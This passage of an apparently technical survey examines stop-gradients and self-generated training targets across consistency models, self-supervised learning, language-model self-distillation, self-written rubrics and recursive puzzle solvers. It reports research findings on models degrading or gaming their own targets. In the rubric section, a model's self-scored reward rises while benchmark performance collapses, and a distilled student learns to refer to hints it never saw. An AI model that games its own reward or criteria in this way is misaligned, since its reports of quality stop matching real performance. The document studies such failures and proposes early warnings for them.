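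These experiments show what training looks like when nothing blocks landscape shaping, but they don't show that detached targets allow it. They suggest that the shaping can be useful, so anyone who removes a stop-gradient to make learning faster may also bring back the influence it was supposed to exclude.

### How a consistency model learns from itself

Image generators that work in one or a few steps also use self-generated targets, and Shen and colleagues fit them into the same template as TD learning. A consistency model takes a noisy image and outputs the finished image at the end of its denoising path. Training takes two neighbouring points on that path and uses the model's output at the less noisy point, behind a stop-gradient, as the target for its output at the noisier one.

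Designers build the model to return its input unchanged at the end of the path, where no noise is left. This output serves the same purpose as the outcome after state C in the A-B-C example. Suppose a path runs through 2.0, 1.5 and 1.2 and ends at the data point 1.0. The model's output at 1.0 is fixed at 1.0. Training first brings the output at 1.2 to 1.0, then the output at 1.5, and finally the output at 2.0. Without this fixed output, a model that output 7 at every point would match all its targets.

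As in MeanFlow, the training points are real images with noise added, so the model cannot make its later task easier by changing which states it reaches.

If neighbouring points are far apart, the target is only a rough approximation. Continuous-time consistency models shrink the distance to zero, and the target then involves the rate at which the model's output changes along the path. Lu and Song, in *Simplifying, Stabilizing and Scaling Continuous-Time Consistency Models* (2024), traced much of the training instability to this rate of change. Their remedies included limiting its size and introducing part of it gradually during training. Limiting its size resembles the normalisation that Nath and colleagues later analysed for flow maps.

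### Removing a stop-gradient from a flow-map generator

Li, Wan and Zhu (2026), in *FlowMap-OPD*, compared training with and without a stop-gradient while everything else stayed the same. They trained a small image generator, the student, to learn from a larger frozen one, the teacher. The student produces an image in four jumps. As in MeanFlow, its network outputs the average velocity $f(t,u,x)$ of a jump, and $f(t,t,x)$ is its velocity at a single instant. Apart from a constant, and with time running from noise to data as before, the loss is

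$$\big\|f(t,t,x) - v_{\text{teacher}}\big\|^2 + \lambda\,\big\|f(t,u,x) - (u-t)\,\mathrm{sg}(D) - f(t,t,x)\big\|^2.$$

The first part gives the network's instantaneous velocity an external target. The second part is the consistency penalty, which compares the network's jumps with its own velocity. $D$ is the rate at which $f(t,u,x)$ changes along the path, and $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight.

Li and colleagues scored the results by FID, like the earlier flow-map experiments. To compute it, we run generated and real images through an image-recognition network and record a long list of features for each image. If $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of those features, with subscripts $g$ for generated and $r$ for real images, then

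$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_g - \mu_r\|^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_g + \Sigma_r - 2(\Sigma_g\Sigma_r)^{1/2}\big).$$

With a single feature, FID is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. It is zero when the two sets have the same mean and standard deviation. The score depends on how many generated images are used and which real images they are compared with. The best student here has an FID of 18.23 on 5,000 generated images and 6.74 on 50,000, where the set of real images was also larger. So we can only compare scores from the same set-up.

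The student started at an FID of 22.68. With the stop-gradient on $D$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, training lowered it to 18.23. When Li and colleagues removed the stop-gradient, FID rose to 31.3 after 25 of the 300 rounds of training and to 82.3 by the end. They attribute the divergence to second derivatives of the network, which appear in the gradient once $D$ is no longer treated as a constant. All configurations used the same random seed, so the variation between runs is unknown, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance.

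This comparison shows only that the stop-gradient made training stable. FID is computed from the finished images, so it would not reveal whether the student's early jumps had changed to suit its later ones, with or without the stop-gradient.

The penalty itself turned out to be necessary but easy to overdo:

| Weight of the consistency penalty | FID after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 21.72 |
| 0.01 | 18.23 |
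| 0.1 | 21.05 |
| 1 | 43.07 |
| 10 | 392.78 |

Without the penalty, the student learned the teacher's velocity, but its long jumps didn't improve. In a separate test with a slightly different schedule of times, this student reached an FID of 19.17 with 16 short jumps but 23.58 with four long ones, which was worse than before training. With a penalty weight of 0.01, four jumps gave 18.14. So the self-generated target carried what the network had learned about short jumps over to its long ones, much as the value of C reached A in the TD example.

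A frozen teacher could also supply targets for the long jumps directly. The network cannot control these targets, but it may still be unable to learn well from them. When the teacher and student came from different pretrained models, the student's FID worsened to 32.84, because the targets included all the differences between the two models as well as what the student was meant to learn.

### When the network moves towards itself

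Li and colleagues also varied the weight while training a text-to-image model, and recorded how well the network agreed with itself and with its teachers. The last column gives the model's accuracy at rendering text in its images, on which the untrained student scored 0.349.

| Weight | Disagreement with itself | Disagreement with the teachers' velocity | Text score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.017 | 0.830 |
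| 0.001 | 0.649 | 0.020 | 0.845 |
| 0.01 | 0.763 | 0.053 | 0.806 |
| 0.1 | 0.401 | 0.088 | 0.646 |
| 1 | 0.179 | 0.171 | 0.340 |

At the largest weight, the network was far more consistent with itself, partly because training had changed its self-generated target. It was also ten times further from its teachers and had learned none of what it could have about rendering text.

This can happen because the stop-gradient covers only $D$. Gradients still flow through the network's own velocity, $f(t,t,x)$, in the penalty, so training can reduce the mismatch by changing either that velocity or the one implied by the long jump. Suppose the teacher's velocity is 1 and the long jump currently implies a velocity of 0. While the implied velocity stays at 0, the loss is lowest when $f(t,t,x) = 1/(1+\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight. This value is 0.99 for $\lambda = 0.01$, 0.5 for $\lambda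 = 1$ and 0.09 for $\lambda = 10$. A network with unlimited capacity could later correct both velocities, but one with limited capacity may have to keep the compromise.

The same thing happened with B and C, whose predictions became less accurate because this made A's easier to match. The network lowers the quality of a target instead of preparing a better starting point for later jumps, so this is not landscape shaping. But it shows that a loss can contain a stop-gradient and still let gradients reach the network's targets.

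Another run with $f(t,t,x)$ detached in the penalty would help to identify the cause, because no gradient would pull the velocity directly towards the jumps. If the disagreement with the teachers still grew with the weight, shared parameters would have to be responsible. Li and colleagues didn't report such a run.

Li and colleagues' student also trains on states that its own jumps produce, which makes it more like a refinement network than an ordinary consistency model is. Its early jumps therefore determine which states its later jumps train on, although no gradient passes from one jump to the next. When Li and colleagues trained it on noisy copies of its finished images instead, FID was 22.56, hardly better than at the start, so the choice of training states accounted for nearly all the improvement. The simplest explanation is that the student trained on the states it would encounter at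 inference, but training on those states would also let early jumps influence what later jumps learn.

If the student's early jumps had become specially suited to its later ones, it should do worse when the number of jumps changes, since each jump would no longer be followed by the one it was suited to. With 4, 5, 8 and 16 jumps, the student trained with a weight of 0.01 scored 18.14, 18.33, 18.33 and 18.56. This is some evidence against strong specialisation to a particular sequence of jumps, but it doesn't rule out a weaker effect, or one that helps later jumps whatever their length. To look for such effects, one could let the student make the first jump and the frozen teacher finish the image, then check whether the student's intermediate states work better for its own later jumps than for the teacher's.

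## Training experiments: self-distillation and collapse

Li and colleagues' image generator could lower its loss by degrading its own target, because a gradient still reached part of that target. This danger is most extreme in methods that learn image features without labels, because their whole target comes from the network and a completely useless output can satisfy it. Researchers have therefore tested the effect of a stop-gradient more directly in these methods than almost anywhere else.

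### Matching two views of one image

Two altered copies, or views, of a photograph are made by cropping it at random and changing its colours. A network called the encoder turns each view into a list of numbers, and training makes the two lists agree. Ideally the encoder keeps what the views share, such as the kind of animal pictured, and drops what differs, such as the crop. But the lists also agree if the encoder outputs the same numbers for every image. This trivial solution reaches the lowest possible loss, but its outputs contain no information about the images. One list is the target for the other and the encoder produces both, so this is the plainest case of a network making its own target easy to match.

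Many earlier methods ruled out the trivial solution by pushing apart the outputs for different images. *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020) showed that training can work without this. In its method, SimSiam, a small extra network called the predictor transforms the first output before the comparison, and a stop-gradient holds the second output fixed. Each view serves in turn as the target. The loss is the negative cosine similarity, which reaches its minimum of −1 when the two vectors point in the same direction.

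"Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning" tested SimSiam by training its encoder on ImageNet photographs without labels, freezing it, and fitting a simple classifier to its features. The classifier reached 67.7% accuracy. Removing only the stop-gradient reduced accuracy to 0.1%, the same as guessing among the 1,000 classes. The loss dropped almost at once to its minimum of −1 and the outputs stopped varying between images, so the network had collapsed rather than failed to train.

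Earlier in 2020, *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues) introduced a similar method, BYOL, in which the target comes from a copy of the encoder whose weights are a slow moving average of the encoder's own. Both groups removed parts of their methods to see which ones mattered. SimSiam's training runs were shorter, so scores can be compared only within each method.

| Method | Version | Accuracy |
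|---|---|---|
| SimSiam | complete | 67.7% |
| SimSiam | no stop-gradient | 0.1% |
| SimSiam | no predictor | 0.1% |
| BYOL | complete | 72.5% |
| BYOL | no predictor | 0.2% |
| BYOL | current encoder as target, behind a stop-gradient | 0.3% |
| BYOL | the same, with a faster-learning predictor | 66.5% |
| BYOL | frozen, untrained network as target | 18.8% |

The sixth row seems to contradict SimSiam, which also uses the current encoder as its target. The seventh suggests that the outcome depends largely on whether the predictor keeps up with the encoder. The last row is surprising because the untrained network's features gave an accuracy of only 1.4%, yet a network trained to predict its outputs across different views reached 18.8%. Grill and colleagues started from this result, reasoning that if a poor target can train a better network, that network can supply the next target.

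These results count against the general argument that information about the targets will get around a stop-gradient. Without the stop-gradient, SimSiam changed its own targets almost immediately, which shows that the trivial solution was easy to reach and that the loss favoured it. With the stop-gradient and the same architecture, data and loss values, it learned useful features instead. The experiment has no sequence of refinement steps, so it doesn't test landscape shaping directly, but it does show that detaching a target can stop a network from exploiting it, even when the exploit would give a perfect score.

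But the stop-gradient doesn't prevent collapse without the predictor. If each view serves in turn as the fixed target in SimSiam's loss, the two detached gradients add up to exactly half of the ordinary gradient, so training moves toward the same trivial solution at half the speed. Chen and He found that the version with only one view as the target also needs the predictor.

### A linear network that collapses

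Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, explained what the predictor does by analysing linear networks. The simplest case has two weights. Suppose each image is a single number with mean 0 and variance 1, and each view adds independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The encoder multiplies its input by $w$ and the predictor multiplies the result by $p$. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two views, the loss is

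$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(p\,w\,x_1 - w\,x_2)^2\big].$$

Collapse means $w = 0$, where every image gives an output of 0. Without a stop-gradient, very small updates change $w$ at the rate

$$-w\big[(1-p)^2 + \sigma^2(1+p^2)\big].$$

The bracket is always positive, so $w$ shrinks to zero whatever the predictor does. With a stop-gradient on $w x_2$, the rate becomes

$$w\,p\,\big[1 - (1+\sigma^2)\,p\big],$$

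and if both weights learn equally fast, $p$ changes at the rate $w^2[1-(1+\sigma^2)p]$. Removing the predictor fixes $p$ at 1, which leaves $w$ changing at the rate $-\sigma^2 w$. It still shrinks to zero, only more slowly.

The cause is regression to the mean. The views are noisy, so the best prediction of one from another is slightly closer to zero than the view itself. Without a predictor, the encoder can only make this correction by shrinking its output. That also shrinks the target, so the next update shrinks the output again. No update's gradient includes the benefit of making the target easier, but repeated updates still drive the target to zero. With a predictor, $p$ can make the correction instead. For $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, the correction is exact at $p = 0.8$, and the encoder then stops shrinking. If both weights start at 1, they fall to 0.8 and stay there.

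Collapse is still possible with both parts in place. The collapsed network and the useful one are both fixed points, and the starting weights determine which one training reaches. In this example, training never changes the difference $w^2 - p^2$. If it starts at $w = 0.5$ and $p = 2$, the difference stays at −3.75, which keeps $p$ above 1.93. The factor in square brackets is then always negative, so $w$ shrinks to zero.

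When the predictor learns faster, fewer starting points can lead to collapse, which fits BYOL's improvement from 0.3% to 66.5%. But if it learns much too fast, it adapts before the encoder has time to grow, and the features stay weak.

Weight decay steadily pulls all weights towards zero, which can cause collapse. If $w$ and $p$ start equal and the decay strength is 0.1, weights that start below about 0.12 collapse and the rest settle near 0.68. At strengths above 0.2, every starting point leads to collapse. But decay also removes the influence of the starting weights, and in practice mild decay raised BYOL's accuracy on a smaller image collection from 70.6% to 74.5%.

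Tian and colleagues gave the theory a harder test by computing the predictor's weights from the statistics of its inputs instead of training them. This reached 72.4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 69.9% for a trained linear predictor and 72.5% for BYOL's usual two-layer one. The theory's equations assume linear networks and very simple data, so success on photographs is good evidence that they describe the important parts of how these networks learn.

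### What remains of collapse

In *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026), Yao, Li and Liu studied networks that learn an output for each image and each class label, and are trained to make an image's output match its label's. In their model, collapse happens only if some images can't be matched to their labels, and a small share of these "frustrated" images is enough to start it. For example, an image that the network can't tell apart from another class pulls the outputs for both labels towards its own, and over time the two labels' outputs move together.

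They found the same pattern on handwritten digits. Without a stop-gradient, accuracy on the training images rose quickly and then fell, even though the loss kept falling. The smallest distance between any two labels shrank towards zero. When they added the stop-gradient, accuracy stayed high and the distance levelled off. The loss remained well above the values it had reached without the stop-gradient, even though the network could have lowered it by merging its labels.

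The comparison covers a single run of 200 epochs (passes through the data). Yao and colleagues note that rare collapses can still happen with a stop-gradient because of random variation, especially in long runs. Collapse can also be partial. If just two labels merge, the network can no longer tell those classes apart but still recognises the others.

In a subtler kind of collapse, the outputs formally use every available dimension but vary noticeably in only a few. *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) calls this "soft collapse" and tracks it with a form of effective rank, the kind of measure that fell in Kumar and colleagues' value networks. Those networks also had detached targets, so a stop-gradient that prevents constant outputs doesn't necessarily keep the features' effective rank high.

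### Constraining the outputs instead

One way to avoid the trivial solution is to forbid it directly. *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) argues that prediction losses need stop-gradients and averaged copies only because they leave out part of the full probability model, and proposes training on all of it. The best-known method of this kind, *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025), is designed to work without a stop-gradient, a delayed copy or a predictor.

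LeJEPA's loss has two parts. One pulls the outputs for different views of an image towards their average. The other, SIGReg, pushes the outputs for a batch of images towards a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction. It projects the outputs onto random directions and compares the resulting numbers for each direction with a standard bell curve. Constant outputs would produce a single spike, so the trivial solution now has a high loss.

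Gradients flow through both sides of the comparison, so the encoder can adjust its own targets, yet it doesn't collapse. Balestriero and LeCun trained about 50 architectures on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and all reached between 91.5% and 95% accuracy. On the full ImageNet, a large network reached 79%. The loss also predicts feature quality well, whereas the losses of earlier methods often predict it poorly. An averaged copy still gives a small improvement for vision transformers, but it is no longer needed to prevent collapse.

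A stop-gradient can prevent this failure, and so can penalising it. A penalty works here because collapsed outputs are easy to describe. A penalty for landscape shaping would be much harder to write down, because a helpful early step alone isn't enough to identify the shaping.

The penalty misses even some cases of collapse. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (November 2026), Das and Chaudhari built batches of 256 outputs with 64 dimensions each, confined each batch to fewer dimensions, and adjusted it to score as well as possible on SIGReg. The test accepted every batch that used only 48 dimensions and 90% of those that used only 32.

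A cloud of outputs spread equally over $r$ of $d$ dimensions is wider in some directions than in others. Its variance differs between random directions by about $2(d-r)/(r(d+2))$, which is 0.010 for 48 dimensions out of 64. Sampling $n$ outputs adds chance variation of about $2/n$, which is 0.008 for $n = 256$, so the two are hard to tell apart. Checking more directions doesn't help, but increasing the batch to 1,024 outputs lowers the chance variation to 0.002, and the test then rejects the 48-dimensional batches.

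These batches came from direct optimisation rather than training an encoder, but Das and Chaudhari also found that trained LeJEPA encoders use far fewer effective dimensions than they have. They don't regard all of this unevenness as harmful. For instance, ambiguous images tend to get outputs of smaller magnitude, so the magnitude is a useful measure of confidence.

Their own method, PolarReg, brings back a stop-gradient. For each output, it computes a slightly shifted version that would bring the batch closer to the desired spread, detaches that version, and trains the output towards it. After 100 epochs on ImageNet, a large network trained this way reached 77.2%, while LeJEPA reached 75.6%.

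Das and Chaudhari prove that, for small moves, this target gives the same gradient as differentiating the penalties directly, just as Flennerhag and colleagues' shifted target reproduced the full gradient. So this stop-gradient, unlike SimSiam's, doesn't remove the pressure to change the outputs as a group.

### When the target contains something new

Language models also train on their own outputs, and the effect depends on whether the target includes anything from outside the model. If a model answers a question with "yes" or "no" equally often, training it to match those probabilities does not change it, because it is already at a fixed point.

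Training a model on a finite sample of its own answers is worse, because sampling errors accumulate. Suppose the model gives two answers with equal probability. If we draw ten answers and set the model's probabilities to their frequencies, we might get six of one and four of the other, and the next round starts from those new probabilities. On average, each round removes a tenth of the remaining variation, measured as the product of the two probabilities. Eventually the model always gives the same answer. It is equally likely to end up with either one, because nothing in the training steers it toward one or the other.

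In on-policy self-distillation, the model attempts a problem without seeing the reference solution. A second instance of the same model, which does see the solution, then gives its own probabilities for the next word at each point in that attempt, and the first instance trains to match them. The target is self-generated, but it includes information that the first instance didn't have.

Some of this information is about where the early steps lead. Suppose a model is equally likely to start with either of two approaches, and the first leads to the reference solution 60% of the time and the second 20%. If a teacher that is given the solution updated its probabilities perfectly, it would choose the first approach with probability $0.5 \times 0.6 / (0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.2) = 0.75$. A student that matches this teacher becomes more likely to start with the first approach because that approach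 leads to the solution more often. Matching a detached target can therefore produce landscape shaping in the narrow sense. Real teachers only approximate this calculation, but the method is meant to improve the route to the answer.

Wu, Kong and colleagues (2026) compared several such methods in *Steer, Don't Tell*. They first trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, until it stopped improving. They then continued training from that point with each method and measured accuracy on three recent mathematics competitions, with eight attempts per problem.

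| Training after the plateau | Best average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Continued reinforcement learning | 61.9% |
| On-policy self-distillation | 64.1% |
| Fine-tuning on solutions written with the reference in view | 62.0% |
| Wu and colleagues' method | 66.8% |

More reinforcement learning followed the third and fourth methods. On-policy self-distillation reached a higher peak accuracy than continued reinforcement learning but declined quickly with further training. Reporting each method's best checkpoint hides this decline and somewhat inflates every score. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the advantage of on-policy self-distillation was only 0.8 points.

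The comparison doesn't isolate why accuracy declined, but a second experiment shows one way an informed teacher can harm its student. Wu and colleagues took 197 problems that the model had failed in all of 64 attempts and selected 16 failed attempts for each. For each attempt, they used the reference solution to write a hint about the error, then had the model continue from a point inside the attempt. In one version, the model with the hint could choose any next word. In the other, it could choose only words that the model without the hint gave a probability above 2%.

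Suppose the model gives three possible words probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 without the hint, and 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60 with it. This restriction removes the third word and rescales the with-hint probabilities of the other two to 0.25 and 0.75. The hint still changes the most likely word from the first to the second, but it can't introduce a word that the model would almost never use without it.

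| Continuations of failed attempts | Free choice | Restricted choice |
|---|---|---|
| Correct continuations | 68.6% | 5.7% |
| Problems solved at least once in 16 | 92.9% | 32.0% |
| Phrases revealing the hint, per attempt | 25.44 | 0.02 |

Free choice produced far more correct solutions, but they were full of phrases that reveal the hint. A student that imitates them can learn to refer to a hint that isn't there. The restriction nearly eliminated these phrases, but it also eliminated most of the correct solutions. The full method still found correct solutions to 147 of the 197 problems by repeating the diagnosis and continuation for up to four rounds, and training on these solutions gave the 66.8% in the earlier table.

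This training uses two sources of outside information, a hint and a program that checks final answers. The hint reaches the target through the model, which can misuse it. The program doesn't change as the model learns, and it rejects every solution with a wrong final answer. It doesn't check whether the reasoning is sound, which is why the freely chosen continuations could pass.

### Models that write their own criteria

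Many requests, such as summarising the evidence on a medical treatment, have no single answer that a program could check. Developers then often use a rubric, a list of criteria that a good response should meet. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) let the model being trained write its own rubrics. For each question, the model searches for evidence and turns what it finds into a rubric. A judge model checks each response against the rubric, and the reward is the fraction of criteria it meets. After a round of training, the updated model writes the rubrics for the next round.

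The rubrics are fixed within each round, and the model gets no reward for writing easy ones. But training uses them to score responses and choose between them, which makes them a stronger kind of self-generated target than an output to match. As a stress test, Mei and colleagues continued for five rounds with a 30-billion-parameter model and measured its performance on three outside benchmarks of research and search tasks.

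| Round | Average benchmark score | Average reward in training | Share of extreme rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 51.3 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 51.1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 22.7 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| 5 | none: training collapsed | 0.19 | 0.77 |

The model improved steadily until round 4 by its own criteria, but its score on the outside benchmarks peaked in round 2 and then fell by more than half. Its round 4 responses were fluent and had the right format and keywords, but they were irrelevant.

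Round 5 ended in an actual fixed point. The training method samples four responses to each question and compares each one's reward $R_i$ with the others:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

Training makes responses with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. After one extremely large update, the model wrote four nearly identical responses every time. Because all four earned the same reward, there were no differences to learn from, and further training could not correct the model even though its responses were useless.

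The rubrics included fresh evidence from the search tool in every round, which helped with individual errors but didn't prevent the collapse. One first-round rubric rewarded responses for recommending that a stroke patient take two kinds of blood thinner together, against standard practice. The second-round rubric for the same question dropped this advice. But the model writes the search queries and selects which findings become criteria, so outside evidence can correct a fact without preserving the overall standard.

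Self-written rubrics also worked well at first. With an 8-billion-parameter model, Mei and colleagues gave the third round's rubrics to a copy that had not been through the earlier rounds. It scored 78.0 on a broad knowledge test, the same as the model that had trained in all three rounds, so the rubrics were useful to a model other than the one that wrote them. Mei and colleagues did not extend this control to the later rounds in which the larger model failed.

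The reward may have risen because the responses became better at satisfying the judge, or because the rubrics became easier to satisfy. Only the second would mean that the model had changed its own target in its favour, and this could happen by accident, since the same weights write both the responses and the rubrics. Grading the fourth round's responses with the first round's rubrics, and vice versa, would help to distinguish these explanations. Mei and colleagues attribute the failure to flaws that build up as each distorted model writes the criteria for the next.

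They propose an early warning based on the share of extreme rewards (those equal to 0 or at least 0.99). They would stop training when this share exceeds both 0.15 and twice its value in the previous round. For the 30-billion model, the rule gives a warning in round 3, one round before the benchmark scores fell. They report that it also works for a 14-billion model, whose scores began to slip in round 3 while its reward was falling. But by their own figures, the share in that round was only about 0.06, well below the threshold, so only one run supports the rule. They also recommend doing no more than three rounds without bringing in rubrics from an outside model.

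## Training experiments: refinement networks with detached steps

Small networks that solve puzzles by refinement come closest to the set-up in question. They detach their state between steps, but most of them use the correct solution from the data, which the network cannot influence, as the target at every step. We can therefore use these fixed-target networks as a baseline for detached training when judging self-generated targets.

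### One-step gradients

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a network of the same name (HRM) with two modules, a fast one that updates several times for each update of a slow one. A short run of these updates, called a segment, ends with a decoded answer. Training compares that answer with the correct solution, adjusts the parameters and starts the next segment from the detached state. With 27 million parameters and only 1,000 training puzzles, HRM solved 55% of Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard Sudokus, while an ordinary network of the same size solved none.

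HRM also cuts the gradient inside each segment. Only the last update of each module receives a gradient, and everything before it counts as a constant. Wang and colleagues justify this with a calculation about fixed points. If the updates have settled at a state $z^*$ with $z^* = F(z^*; \theta)$, then

$$\frac{\partial z^*}{\partial \theta} = (I + J + J^2 + \cdots)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta},$$

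where $J$ describes how an update's output changes with the state it starts from. The $I$ gives the effect of the parameters in the last update, $J$ their effect through the update before it, and so on. The one-step gradient keeps only $I$, so it drops exactly the credit that earlier updates would get for their effect on later ones.

If the state were a single number and $J$ were 0.5, the full sum would be 2. Dropping every term after the first would halve the gradient without changing its direction, so detaching would only slow training. When the state has many components, the direction can change as well, and if the state hasn't settled, the formula doesn't apply.

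### Putting part of the gradient back

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) objects in *Less is More* that HRM uses the approximation after only four updates, while its state is still changing. The paper's alternative, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), is a single two-layer network that carries forward its current answer and a scratch state. One recursion updates the scratch state six times and then the answer once. In each segment, TRM runs two recursions without gradients, then runs a third and backpropagates through all seven of its updates. It still detaches everything between segments, and the target is still the correct solution.

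TRM solved 87.4% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, compared with 56.5% when it used one-step gradients and otherwise the same settings. Backpropagating through only the last four of the seven updates was no better than backpropagating through all seven.

The scratch state has no target of its own, so its updates are trained only through their contribution to the answer. TRM's longer gradient gives the early updates credit for that contribution. This is landscape shaping in the narrow sense, confined to one recursion. Removing most of that credit lowered the score on this benchmark by 31 points, but the drop doesn't show what the early updates learned to do.

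Developers therefore have a practical reason to weaken a stop-gradient, and TRM did so within four months of HRM's publication. Memory limited how far this could go, since TRM ran out of memory with twelve scratch updates per recursion instead of six.

Detaching doesn't always hurt performance so much. Huang and colleagues argue that cutting the gradient makes long chains easier to train. *Flow Reasoning Models* reached 99.2% on Sudoku-Extreme with no gradient between refinements. That network's state is a complete draft of the solution, so every update has its own target. How much detaching hurts may depend mainly on whether the intermediate states have useful targets, but the two networks differ in too many other ways for this comparison to settle the question.

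### A self-generated target for when to stop

HRM does have one self-generated target. After each segment, a small extra output estimates the chance that the current answer is correct and the value of continuing. The target for the first estimate comes from the data, and is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The target for the second is the higher of the network's own two estimates after the next segment. This is Q-learning, with stopping and continuing as the two actions. As in the A-B-C example, a correct answer in segment 3 can affect what the network learns at segment 1 through the targets alone.

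This score determines when to stop, not which intermediate state the network produces, so it leaves little room for landscape shaping. Its loss also trains the rest of the network, but it rewards accurate estimates rather than high ones. The score does affect which states get training, because a new puzzle replaces each one that stops. On Sudoku-Extreme, the network trained for fewer than two segments per puzzle on average, but it runs all 16 at test time.

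Wang and colleagues trained this output without a delayed copy of the network. They attribute its stability to weight decay and normalisation layers, which keep the parameters bounded. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) uses the same pair of targets. Jolicoeur-Martineau removed the self-generated target and kept only the estimate of whether the answer is correct. Accuracy went from 86.1% to 87.4%, a difference Jolicoeur-Martineau does not treat as significant.

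### Feeding an estimate back in

Diffusion models, which turn noise into data over many steps, can also refine their own estimates. In *Analog Bits*, Chen, Zhang and Hinton (2022) used self-conditioning, which gives the model its previous estimate of the finished data as an extra input. During training, this input is sometimes blank. At other times, the model makes an estimate with the input blank, then receives that estimate in a second pass. Usually, a stop-gradient keeps gradients from flowing back from the second pass into the first, and the target for the second pass comes from the data.

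During inference, the model feeds its estimates back many times, but it was trained with only blank inputs and first estimates. *Flow Reasoning Models* measured the effect of this mismatch on puzzle solving. Its remedy, Fixed-Point Forcing, runs the network for several refinement steps during training, detaches the resulting estimate and uses it as the extra input. The target remains the correct solution. The scores are averages over three training runs.

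| Training | Sudoku-Extreme | Zebra (logic puzzles) | Maze-Unique |
|---|---|---|---|
| No self-conditioning | 13.1% | 62.3% | 77.6% |
| Self-conditioning | 32.6% | 36.9% | 96.2% |
| With Fixed-Point Forcing | 99.2% | 99.9% | 98.0% |

The first two Zebra scores varied widely between runs, but the Sudoku result is clear. With ordinary self-conditioning, the network's estimates changed less with each refinement step, while their error against the correct solution grew. The size of these changes predicted whether an answer was correct no better than chance. After Fixed-Point Forcing, the same measure separated correct from incorrect answers almost perfectly.

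Karpukhin and Alanov (2026), in *Scout-Refine-Correct*, ran into the same problem with images. They trained a self-conditioned generator on ImageNet and let it re-estimate the finished image repeatedly before each step. The estimates converged, but FID stalled at about 13.3 no matter how many rounds they used. They attribute this to ordinary training, which always starts from a mixture of noise and a real image. The model never encounters states produced by its own wrong estimates, so it never learns to recover from them.

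Their method adds that lesson. The model looks a few steps ahead, without gradients, and uses what it finds to estimate the finished image. It then takes a step guided by that estimate. Training mixes the states it reaches with some of the original noise and teaches the model to head from there to the real image. If $z$ is such a state at time $t$ and $x_1$ is the real image, the target velocity is

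$$\frac{x_1 - z}{1 - t}.$$

For instance, if the correct value is 1 and the model has reached 0.2 at time 0.5, the target velocity is 1.6, which would bring the model to 1 at time 1.

With these correction losses, FID fell to 7.26, with 550 network evaluations per image. Without the correction after the guided step, looking further ahead no longer improved the images. Without the correction after the look-ahead, the best FID was 9.43. The standard generator scored 14.52 with 50 evaluations, but Karpukhin and Alanov lowered that to 9.54 just by making it follow the class label more strongly. The corrections therefore account for only part of the drop from 14.52 to 7.26.

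They also found that settling can hinder improvement. When training kept the ordinary loss on self-conditioned inputs, the estimates hardly changed after the second round of refinement. When they dropped that loss, quality improved in the first round, but later rounds kept changing the images substantially instead of converging.

The remedy in both studies kept the stop-gradient and the external target. Training on the network's own intermediate states was enough to change the landscape greatly. This isn't landscape shaping in the narrow sense, because it was the later steps that adapted.

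### Where the steps settle

If training on the correct target at every segment taught the network to produce the right answer from any state on every puzzle, it could never settle on a wrong one. But training covers only some puzzles and states, and doesn't directly determine what the network does on the others. Suppose the correct answer is 1 and training visits only states between 0 and 1. The network may learn to move all of these to 1 and still leave a state of −1 unchanged.

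HRM doesn't reliably keep a correct answer, even on easy puzzles. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* tested it on nearly finished Sudokus, some with just one empty cell. HRM held on to the solution only about 75% of the time, and sometimes never found it. The paper attributes this to one-step gradients, which train every segment to solve a very hard puzzle at once and give the model little practice with nearly solved ones. Adding easier puzzles to the training data removed the instability and raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 55.0% to 59.9%. This supports the explanation about practice, but it doesn't show whether longer gradients would have helped, because the fix changed the training data.

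The same paper mapped a case with two resting points, one correct and one wrong. The state moved to whichever was closer to its starting position. The wrong resting point had fewer Sudoku rule violations than the states around it, so small changes to the answer only made it look worse.

However, a network that gives a wrong answer may be unfinished rather than stuck. In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two trained TRMs on 1,000 hard Sudokus for 512 steps instead of the usual 16. The share solved rose from 59.2% to 87.5% for one network and from 74.4% to 91.9% for the other, so more than two thirds of the apparent failures had only needed more steps.

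For the first network, they also measured the factor by which one step multiplies a small displacement along the state's direction of travel. A factor below 1 means the displacement shrinks. At step 512, the median factor was about 0.3 for solved puzzles and 2.09 for unsolved ones, whose states were still moving strongly. Of the 875 solved puzzles, 859 stayed solved throughout, and the other 16 lapsed but recovered. Even solved states were stable only in some directions. In the most sensitive direction, a small displacement grew about 27-fold in one step, though it died away within 16 steps.

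Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners*, found both kinds of failure in TRMs. Some states kept changing, and others settled on a wrong answer. In one settled case, a further update changed the state by only 0.00002% of its size. When saved failed states were changed at random, none went on to reach a correct answer at any strength tested.

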